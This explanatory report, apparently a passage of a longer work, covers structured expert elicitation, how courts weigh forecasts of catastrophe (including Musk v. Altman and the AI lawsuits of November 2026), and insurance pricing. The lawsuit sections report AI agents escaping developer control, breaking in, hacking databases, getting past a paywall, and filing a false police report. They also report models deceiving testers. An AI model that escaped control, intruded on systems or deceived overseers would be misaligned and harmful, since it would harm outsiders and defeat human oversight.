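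The cut-off also ensures that experts maximize their long-run expected weight only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts often try each possible value and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This can leave only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke says that the others are not "rejected", because the remaining experts already capture their input, but an opponent whose preferred expert has a weight of zero may disagree.

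### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC

Cooke's model is mainly a way to weigh experts. Other protocols concentrate on how the experts interact and who settles the final answer:

| Protocol | How the experts interact | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | They fill in anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary after each | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | They answer privately, discuss their differences, then answer privately again | An average, with equal or performance-based weights |
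| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | They answer privately, then discuss the results with a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| SSHAC (Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee), at its most demanding level | They examine shared data and challenge each other's models in a series of workshops | A distribution meant to represent the whole informed community |

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their highest estimate was initially 100 times the lowest, but only about twice the lowest by the end. Delphi's anonymity protects junior experts from pressure from senior ones, but people may still move toward the median just because it is the median. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke,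 2025) examined 40 panels for which the true answers were available and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

In SHELF, the experts agree on a probability distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They can accept this distribution without giving up their own views. This is convenient for a regulator, who gets one distribution and a record of the arguments behind it, but it depends on a facilitator who can restrain dominant members.

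SSHAC grew out of two studies in the 1980s, one for the NRC and one for the electric power industry, that gave very different estimates of the earthquake danger to nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis review, led a committee to find out why they differed. It concluded in 1997 that much of the difference came from how the two studies had used their experts, and proposed a common process. Experts first hear scientists argue for competing models, and must then evaluate all the models rather than advocate for their own. A separate panel reviews the process throughout.

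Cooke's model and SSHAC have different aims. A SSHAC study should give roughly a tenth of the weight to a theory that a tenth of qualified scientists find convincing, but Cooke's model could give it all or none of the weight. Opponents may find a SSHAC result easier to accept because it includes their view. However, if the whole community is wrong, the SSHAC result will reproduce the mistake.

### Tests of performance weighting

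Researchers test Cooke's model by calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and checking whether the weighted combination does better than a simple average on the rest. They can rarely test it against the true values of the quantities being elicited, because people use elicitation mostly for quantities that nobody can observe in time.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions used to calculate the weights. Colson and Cooke then calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20 percent, using every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the two methods were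 equally good. In one study, of surgical procedures, it did worse on every split.

Earlier tests had been less favorable. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, a result that chance could easily produce. Lin and Cheng later applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke answer that this approach is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question shifts weight toward the expert who did worse on it. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 percent. The coin lands heads as often as tails, so the experts deserve equal weight and their average is exactly right. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the weighted forecast gives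 the missing tail only a 32 percent chance.

The 2020 paper extended the results to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 of them. Its advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. The advantage was much larger in studies whose best expert had a high calibration score.

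A good score might still be luck. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts 1,000 times per study, which created artificial experts who differed only by chance. If real experts also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Weighting still has to correct for many poorly calibrated experts. In the same paper, only 133 of 516 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, a level that about 95 percent of well-calibrated experts would reach.

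Cooke co-wrote most of these studies supporting his own method, but the data are public, so critics can repeat the analysis. There is good evidence that performance weighting usually improves a panel's answers to questions like the seed questions.

### Seed questions and events nobody has seen

In a 2012 elicitation on the ice sheets, one seed question was how much mass Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–10. Experts who answer such questions well may be no better than others at predicting whether West Antarctica's ice will collapse. Tests that divide the seed questions into two groups cannot show whether they are, because both groups contain the same kind of question.

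Supporters can answer that the seed questions test how well experts judge the limits of their own knowledge, and that this skill should carry over to new questions better than factual knowledge does. The shuffling test supports part of this answer by showing that some experts are consistently better than others across a range of questions in their field. But it does not show that they stay better when the physics changes. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* argues that calibrating experts against known data can be difficult when the phenomenon is unprecedented and poorly understood.

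*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* offers some direct evidence on expert accuracy, from forecasts made decades in advance. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. In the study's counterfactual analysis, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. A long record of accurate forecasts can therefore depend on the most consequential event not having happened.

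Ten seed questions can be enough to show that an expert's 5 percent tails are far too thin, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an event the expert puts at one in a million is really one in 10,000. Seed questions are therefore more convincing when the target is an ordinary quantity with wide uncertainty than when it is a very rare event. They are also more convincing when they involve the same mechanism as the target. For a question about Antarctic ice loss, for example, the recent behavior of an Antarctic glacier is a better seed than that of an Icelandic one.

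### Volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy planned to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, near a volcano that erupted about 80,000 years ago. Federal rules allowed the department to ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening per year. In 1996 ten earth scientists, following a process much like SSHAC's, estimated the chance that magma would cut through the repository. Their combined average was 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90 percent range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million.

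The average was just above the threshold, so the department had to calculate what an eruption would do to the waste. But the threshold was well inside the range, and a slightly different panel could have come out below it. Nevada, which opposed the repository, relied on scientists with a different theory of how the region's magma forms, which allowed for more frequent eruptions. NRC staff had also used estimates as high as one in 10 million.

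After surveys and drilling provided new information about buried volcanoes, a second elicitation in 2008 roughly doubled the average. The new figure was still inside the original range, which suggests that the first panel had not been badly overconfident. NRC staff accepted the department's treatment of volcanic risk in 2014. By then the government had abandoned the project and the licensing hearing had stopped, so no judge ruled on Nevada's objections.

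### Deaths from fine particles

In 2006 EPA completed an expert elicitation on how many deaths the United States would prevent by reducing fine particles in the air. Such deaths were not unprecedented, but nobody could identify them individually. Preventing them accounted for up to 90 percent of the monetary benefits in EPA's analyses of air pollution rules, and industry groups had long disputed whether the particles caused them. EPA had based its margins of error largely on the statistical errors in single studies, which don't account for the possibility that a study measured exposure badly or missed another cause.

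Twelve experts gave separate answers in long interviews. Ten put the chance that fine particles cause premature death at 90 percent or more, and the other two put it at 70 and 35 percent. EPA calculated the effects of its new daily limit separately from each expert's distribution instead of combining the answers. It reported between 1,200 and 13,000 deaths prevented per year, worth roughly $9 billion to $75 billion, and estimated the cost at $5.4 billion.

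Even a critic of the rule who relied on the most skeptical of the twelve experts would find that the benefits exceeded the cost, which made the result more persuasive than a single average. However, the interviewers did not use seed questions to weight the experts, and several of the twelve had led or worked on the studies in dispute. If those studies shared a fault, the experts' agreement would not have revealed it.

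### The collapse of ice sheets

Computer models of ice sheets still leave out or simplify processes that could make large parts of Antarctica collapse into the sea. Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's model to estimate how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level, with 16 seed questions. Eight of the 20 experts whose answers they kept had calibration scores above their cut-off of 0.01. The weighted combination gave these results for the rise between 2000 and 2100:

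| Warming by 2100 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 3–81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 7–178 cm |

After adding the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers, they found a 5 percent chance that sea level would rise by more than 2.38 meters with 5 °C of warming. The upper end of their "likely" range for the ice sheets' contribution was almost three times the IPCC's 2013 figure for comparable warming.

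The experts also estimated how the processes depend on each other, for example how likely Greenland is to lose an extreme amount of ice to melting if it also loses an extreme amount through glaciers flowing into the sea. Including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15 percent. Ignoring them would have made the worst outcomes look too unlikely.

The choice of cut-off could have been controversial, because the value that scored best on the seed questions would have left only two experts with any weight. Bamber and colleagues instead chose 0.01 to keep experts from both the American and the European workshops, and report that this changed the projections only modestly. The weights had made a larger difference in an earlier exercise with nine experts, which assumed 3 °C of warming. Equal weights gave an average rise of 62 centimeters, and performance weights, which relied on two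 experts, gave 34.

In 2015 two Dutch scientists re-analyzed the 2012 elicitation by averaging the experts' percentiles. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, tested that approach on 33 elicitations, and in 18 of them the resulting ranges failed a standard test of calibration. The IPCC's next report, in 2021, used the 2019 elicitation but kept it apart from its main projections. It stated with "low confidence" that a sea-level rise approaching two meters by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. A planner building a sea wall could use this warning without treating the 5 percent as an established probability.

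### When elicitation is useful

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) considers elicitation a valuable addition to other evidence when someone has to decide before the necessary research is finished. The abuses he describes include treating it as a cheap alternative to that research and asking people who know a great deal about a subject but have no basis for predicting it. He is more doubtful about elicitation the further a question moves from natural science and well-tested models toward how individuals and societies will behave.

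He also thinks it is generally better not to combine experts' answers. If half a panel believes that a chemical is harmless below a certain dose and the other half believes that every dose is dangerous, the average may describe a view that no panelist holds. EPA could follow this advice in 2006 because every expert's answer supported the same conclusion. An insurer that has to set one price cannot follow it, and neither can a regulator who must compare a risk with a single threshold, as at Yucca Mountain. They can still publish the separate answers next to the combined one, so that readers can see whether the decision depends on one or two people.

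Volcanoes and ice sheets are suitable subjects for expert elicitation by Morgan's standard, because the outcome depends on physics that the experts study. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend structured and calibrated elicitation for AI risk, which depends partly on what criminals, companies and governments will do.

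## How courts decide whether to hear and believe a forecast of catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe has to pass several tests before a court will act on it, and even an accurate probability can fail any of them. In the United States, a judge first decides whether the plaintiff may sue, then whether the evidence is relevant and comes from a reliable method. If so, the judge or jury decides whether to believe it.

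### Standing

American federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. The American collider suit failed partly for lack of standing.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government monitor foreigners abroad, fearing that the government would intercept their conversations with clients and sources. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue because a future injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito listed five steps that would all have to happen before the government intercepted any of their conversations. He gave no probabilities, but if each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 17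 percent.

In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that the harm be "certainly impending". In 2014 it treated the two standards as alternatives. It has not assigned a probability to either.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit found a very small risk enough to hear the case. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to exemptions that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The judges first found the danger too remote, then changed their minds on rehearing. They accepted a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about one in 200,000 because the group had nearly half a million members, two to four of whom could be expected to develop the disease as a result. The group then lost on other grounds.

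The size of the group matters because the members' risks are largely independent. With 490,000 members, the chance that at least one would get cancer is about 91 percent. But if a single disaster with a one in 200,000 chance would kill all the members together, the chance that any of them dies is one in 200,000 however large the group is. The reasoning in *NRDC v. EPA* therefore fits a global catastrophe less well than a hazard that harms people independently. The D.C. Circuit narrowed that reasoning in 2007, when it required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after the increase.

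A better precedent for catastrophes is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the state wanted EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that a ruling could reduce it to some extent. But the state had already lost coastline to rising seas, and the justices gave it extra consideration because it was a state.

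State courts set their own rules on standing. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The *Clapper* majority, by contrast, refused to count money the plaintiffs spent to avoid surveillance, because anyone could then obtain standing by spending money out of fear. California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any injury.

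### Relevance and reliability

Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most evidence passes this test. The legal claim determines which facts matter, so the chance that a product will cause a disaster is relevant to whether its maker is endangering the public but not to whether the maker paid its suppliers. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, for example because it would frighten jurors into deciding emotionally.

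Expert testimony must also be reliable. The leading American case is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which two families brought because their sons had been born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method and suggested several questions:

- Can other people test the method, and have they done so?
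- Have other scientists reviewed and published it?
- How often does it give wrong answers?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

An expert who gives a probability for something that has never happened will have trouble answering the questions about testing and error rates. But the list is flexible, and the expert can answer in part with results from seed questions, or with a model that has correctly predicted smaller accidents.

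*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) added a test of the reasoning that connects the data to the conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals in the electrical equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice injected with massive doses developed a different type of cancer. The Supreme Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word.

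Regulators routinely extrapolate from high doses in mice to low doses in people. They can do so because they are deciding how cautious to be, while Joiner had to prove what had caused his own illness. In a forecast about AI, the gap between evidence and conclusion is widest when an expert goes directly from an observation, such as a model deceiving its testers, to the end of humanity. A judge would have less reason to exclude the forecast if the expert described the steps in between, with evidence for each.

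Since December 2023, Rule 702, which governs expert evidence in federal courts, has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. The committee that drafted the change explained that many judges had wrongly left juries to assess weaknesses in the foundations of expert opinions. The 50 percent threshold applies to the quality of the expert's work, so an expert may testify that a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening if the judge finds the method behind that estimate sound.

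California judges can also exclude expert forecasts that are speculative. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that the university's botched clinical trial had cost it up to $1.2 billion in profits. Its expert reasoned that the company was as innovative as the world's largest implant makers and would have grown as they did. The trial judge excluded the forecast as speculative, and the California Supreme Court agreed. The company had earned about $100,000 in its best year, so the dispute was largely about the reference class, meaning which companies it should be compared with.

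Critics object that these rules favor whoever benefits from ignorance. If a company has not studied its product's dangers, the plaintiff's expert has less data and a wider gap between that data and the conclusion. Defenders reply that lawyers choose experts for their conclusions, and that jurors have little but credentials to go on when two experts disagree about a method.

### Extinction testimony in Musk v. Altman

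In 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal district court in Oakland, had to apply these rules to a forecast of human extinction. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose for profit. Musk's AI expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI's lawyer told the judge that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which adds up to between 10 and 26 percent. According to Local News Matters, the lawyer argued that this figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors worry about their own families. Musk's lawyers cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that there was a risk, and did not defend a number.

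In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 25, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected OpenAI's argument that Russell's opinions were irrelevant. She found that the risks of AI were directly related to Musk's theory of the case. She let Russell testify that AI was transformative, that it posed substantial risks without further progress in controlling it, and that companies had strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded only his fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addressed them.

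Her first reason was that the extinction probabilities in Russell's report came from other people. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court. Her second reason was that, under Rule 403, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value as evidence to the extent that it relied on unsupported probabilities.

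The same order admitted a much less orthodox estimate from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, who attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that Wazzan had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the situation was unusual and that Wazzan had explained his range. He had based it on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own AI company, and his nonfinancial contributions. She left the complaint about convenient factors for the jury to weigh.

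Wazzan had derived his own number and could answer questions about each step, but nobody could cross-examine the people who produced Russell's figures. An expert who had worked out a probability of extinction and could explain it would therefore have avoided the first objection. The second would have been harder to avoid, because a probability of extinction can frighten people in a way that an estimate of a company's value does not.

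Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised the matter again on April 30, and Gonzalez Rogers gave a different reason for refusing. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. This reason concerns the scope of the case, which makes it closer to a ruling on relevance, but it would not apply to a suit over safety itself.

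Russell then testified about risks including cyberattacks and AI systems with the wrong goals, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Proof and the doubling of risk

Once a judge has admitted the evidence, a civil plaintiff must still meet the "more likely than not" standard. If an illness has many possible causes, some American courts treat this as a question of arithmetic. The relative risk is the rate of the illness among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. If it is *R*, the share of exposed patients' cases that exceeds the normal number is

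1 − 1/*R*

This is the same attributable fraction that climate scientists calculate for heatwaves. It passes 50 percent when *R* passes 2. When the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges required the families to show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of limb defects. None of their experts could do so, and the families lost.

Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 unexposed people get a disease. A strict version of the rule gives these results for every 10,000 exposed people:

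| Relative risk | Cases | Cases above the normal 20 | Attributable fraction | Patients who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% | None |
| 1.9 | 38 | 18 | 47% | None |
| 2.1 | 42 | 22 | 52% | All 42 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 67% | All 60 |

At a relative risk of 1.9, the company pays nothing although its product caused at least 18 illnesses, while at 2.1 it pays 42 people, perhaps 20 of whom would have fallen ill anyway. Some scholars would instead have the company pay every patient in proportion to the fraction of illnesses attributable to the product. Lliuya similarly asked RWE to pay a share of flood protection costs equal to the company's share of emissions.

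The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the more basic objection that the formula counts only extra cases, although an exposure can also make people ill earlier than they would have been. At a relative risk of 1.5, ten of 30 cases are extra, but the exposure might also have brought forward the other 20 and so harmed all 30 patients. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether it did unless they understand the biology. If the exposure protects nobody, the formula therefore gives a minimum for the probability that it contributed to a patient's illness.

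The ratio is also an average over a group, and a patient with no other risk factors may have a stronger claim than the average suggests. Courts differ on how much this matters. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a form of the doubling rule in 1997, while other American courts accept a lower ratio if there is other evidence of causation. Judges of the UK Supreme Court disagreed about the rule in 2011.

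A plaintiff could calculate a ratio for an unprecedented harm only from a model, as climate scientists do, and would then have to defend the model. Courts also use the rule to decide who caused an injury after it has happened, but someone who wants to prevent a disaster has to persuade a court that the danger is serious enough to act on now.

### Injunctions and small chances of large harms

Damages compensate people for a loss, while an injunction orders someone to stop or change what they are doing. When deciding whether to grant an injunction, a judge considers what each side would lose from a wrong decision, so a small chance of a very large harm can count for more than it does in a claim for damages.

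In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered a Minnesota company to stop dumping waste rock into Lake Superior, even though it found that nobody had shown harm to be more likely than not. The company was dumping 67,000 tons a day, and fibers resembling asbestos had reached Duluth's drinking water. The court found that the fibers gave reasonable cause for medical concern, which was enough under a water pollution law that covered discharges "endangering" health. The trial judge had closed the plant, but the appeals court gave the company time to build a disposal site on land because immediate closure would have put about 3,000 people out of work. The dumping ended in 1980.

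The court chose a milder order, which reduced the cost of a false alarm and so lowered the probability needed for action in the simple model of the two errors. If closure would cost a tenth as much as the feared harm, it makes sense only when the probability of that harm is above 9 percent. An equally effective order that costs a tenth as much as closure makes sense above 1 percent.

In US federal courts, a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is "likely", not merely possible. The Supreme Court held this in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), where environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. California's state courts consider both the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer while the case continues, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.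 English courts can also act against a threatened injury, and the Court of Appeal held in *Hooper v Rogers* (1974) that no fixed degree of probability applies. The German court in the RWE case accepted a similar principle but found a 1 percent chance of flooding over 30 years too low.

A plaintiff's chance of winning is different from the chance that the harm will occur. A judge might be 90 percent sure that a company is breaking the law but think a catastrophe has only a 1 percent chance. In another case, the judge might think a catastrophe is likely but find no law against causing the risk. Only the plaintiff in the first case has a good claim, and even that plaintiff may fail to show a federal court that harm is likely.

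An injunction must also reduce the danger. Suppose a technology has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a freeze on some of its developers would lower this only to 24 percent because others would continue. The freeze would do more good than harm only if the catastrophe would be more than 100 times as harmful as the freeze. Human extinction may well meet that condition, but the judge would need evidence about how much the freeze would reduce the risk, as well as about the risk itself.

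### The Stop AI trial

Forecasts of catastrophe also come up in criminal cases. Russell testified at the San Francisco trial of a protester from Stop AI, a group that wants to halt advanced AI development, and the jury convicted the protester.

California's necessity defense requires defendants to prove that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one they avoided, and reasonably believed the act was necessary. Jurors could accept an expert's entire forecast and still reject the defense because the protester could have lobbied legislators or because the disaster was years away. The conviction is therefore poor evidence of whether jurors believed Russell.

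In 2008, an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they climbed the chimney of a coal-fired power station and painted on it. The climate scientist James Hansen testified about the damage from the station's emissions. English law at the time gave the activists a defense if they had honestly believed that property elsewhere needed immediate protection and that their actions were reasonable. Hansen could also point to warming that had already happened, and link a known quantity of emissions to its effects.

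### The lawsuits of November 2026

The suit that four nonprofits filed against five AI developers on November 12 is about safety itself, so the objection that Gonzalez Rogers made in April would not apply. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that equals or surpasses humans
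- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs want the court to halt more capable AI systems and to stop AI from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They sued in state court under California's Unfair Competition Law, a choice that helps them with standing. Swenson reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to address the dangers, the kind of injury that California's supreme court accepted in 2023. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled.

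The Unfair Competition Law mostly lets plaintiffs enforce other laws, and Congress has not banned the development of superhuman AI. The case may therefore depend largely on the plaintiffs' argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which in California includes anything that injures health or interferes with the use of property on a large enough scale. A judge might also decide that legislators should be the ones to freeze an entire technology.

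Much of the evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites a paper in which Google DeepMind discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

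These quotations avoid the problem that kept Russell's figures out, because courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own authorized out-of-court statements against it. But Amodei's estimate is evidence against Anthropic, not against Google or Meta. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI can argue that he was not speaking for it.

Amodei's 25 percent estimate has no published derivation, which is a bigger weakness. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction or something much milder, and the estimate has no time limit and is not conditional on any one company's actions. If an independent expert offered it, a judge could exclude it under *Joiner* or *Sargon*. Being an executive does not make his estimate more accurate, and his motives are unclear, since executives might exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful or understate it to reassure investors.

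The statements are better evidence of what the companies knew. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring paint companies to help pay for removing lead paint from homes, in part because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. A chief executive who has publicly given disaster a one in four chance would struggle to claim that nobody had considered the risk. But a company can know about a possible danger without knowing its probability, and the plaintiffs also need evidence of the danger itself.

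The plaintiffs rely on recent incidents for that. Besides the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the complaint describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database, got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the plaintiffs can prove these events, they will show that the companies sometimes lose control of their systems and that this harms outsiders.

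Without a model of the remaining steps, a court cannot infer from these incidents how likely a global catastrophe is. The companies can also argue that they have fixed the faults, and that a court should deal with hacking by ordering better containment. That argument is weaker if similar incidents continue after the fixes.

California sued OpenAI four days later, on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same unfair competition law and on public nuisance, but its main claims are about what has already happened. It calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents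 had escaped, and misled customers about its precautions.

The state can win on these claims without proving any probability of extinction. It has to prove that OpenAI was careless or misleading and that outsiders were in danger, which are ordinary questions for a court. State officials also have an advantage when they ask for an injunction before trial. If a statute provides for an injunction and officials show that they will probably win, California judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant unless the defendant shows otherwise.

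According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is evidence that the July attack was not a single accident, but it doesn't give a meaningful failure rate without the number of tests and a definition of losing control. Eighty failures in 800 tests would be far worse than 80 in 80 million. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents, which weakens any objection from the company that the number of tests is missing.

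The penalties may matter less than the injunction. California law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000 if the court counted each as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September, before trial, it requested a temporary injunction against new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. This request is closer to the order in *Reserve Mining* than a freeze would be, because OpenAI could continue once it accepted the guardrails. The motion was still pending in mid-November. By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, a spokesperson told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI can now argue that an order is unnecessary,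 and Florida can answer that without one the company could resume training at any time.

Slowing down carries a legal risk too. Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The companies could defend a court-ordered freeze as obedience to the court, but a pause they arranged among themselves would be harder to defend, even if they sincerely feared a catastrophe.

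## How insurers price or refuse a risk without loss history

An insurer does not have to decide whether a forecast of catastrophe is true. It has to decide whether it can charge enough to take the risk, and its premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + charge for capital + expenses

The expected loss is the probability of a claim multiplied by its size. Capital is the money an insurer holds to pay claims in a bad year, and the investors who supply it want a return. European Union rules set the acceptable chance of insolvency at 0.5 percent a year (Kousky 2018), so an insurer needs enough capital for all but the worst year in 200.

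### When capital dominates the price

Suppose 1,000 companies each buy $1 million of cover against a software fault. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of claiming the full amount, so the expected loss is $10,000 per policy. Expenses are $2,000 per policy, and investors want 8 percent a year on their capital.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1% chance a year of a software fault that leads to a full claim. If the faults are independent, the insurer should expect ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 19. Premiums cover the expected $10 million, and investors supply the other $9 million needed to pay 19 claims. If all the companies use the same software and one fault affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Premiums still cover only $10 million, so investors have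 to supply $990 million.

| Per policy | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Charge for capital | $720 | $79,200 |
| Expenses | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium | $12,720 | $91,200 |

The probability of a claim is the same in both columns, but the premium in the second is seven times as high. Few companies would pay $91,200 for cover that returns $10,000 on average. *Explaining the Failure to Insure Catastrophic Risks* (2012) applies this reasoning to homeowners, who may be quite rational to go without disaster insurance.

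Even weakly correlated losses can make an insurer's total loss much more variable. If *n* similar policies have an average correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total loss is √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) times what it would be if they were independent. A correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the standard deviation by 3.3 for 1,000 policies and by 32 for 100,000. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but when losses are correlated in this way, it mostly increases the loss in the worst year.

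The 0.5 percent rule can also make cover too cheap. If the shared fault had a one in 1,000 chance per year, it would be rarer than the one-in-200-year loss the rule covers, so the rule would require no capital for it. The insurer could charge $3,000 per policy but would be unable to pay claims if the fault occurred.

### Charging for ambiguity

Insurers also charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports a survey of actuaries (who recommend prices), underwriters (who decide whether to offer cover and at what price) and reinsurers (who insure other insurers). All three groups gave higher prices when the probability was ambiguous, meaning that experts disagreed widely about it, and higher still if the size of the loss was also uncertain.

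One of the actuaries who wrote down their reasoning priced a $100,000 loss with a 35 percent chance at its expected value, $35,000, when the probability was well established. When the probability was ambiguous, the same actuary multiplied that price by 1.25, labeled the multiplier a "Conf factor", and asked for $43,750. In a related survey, underwriters who priced earthquake cover charged about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much when both the probability and the loss were uncertain.

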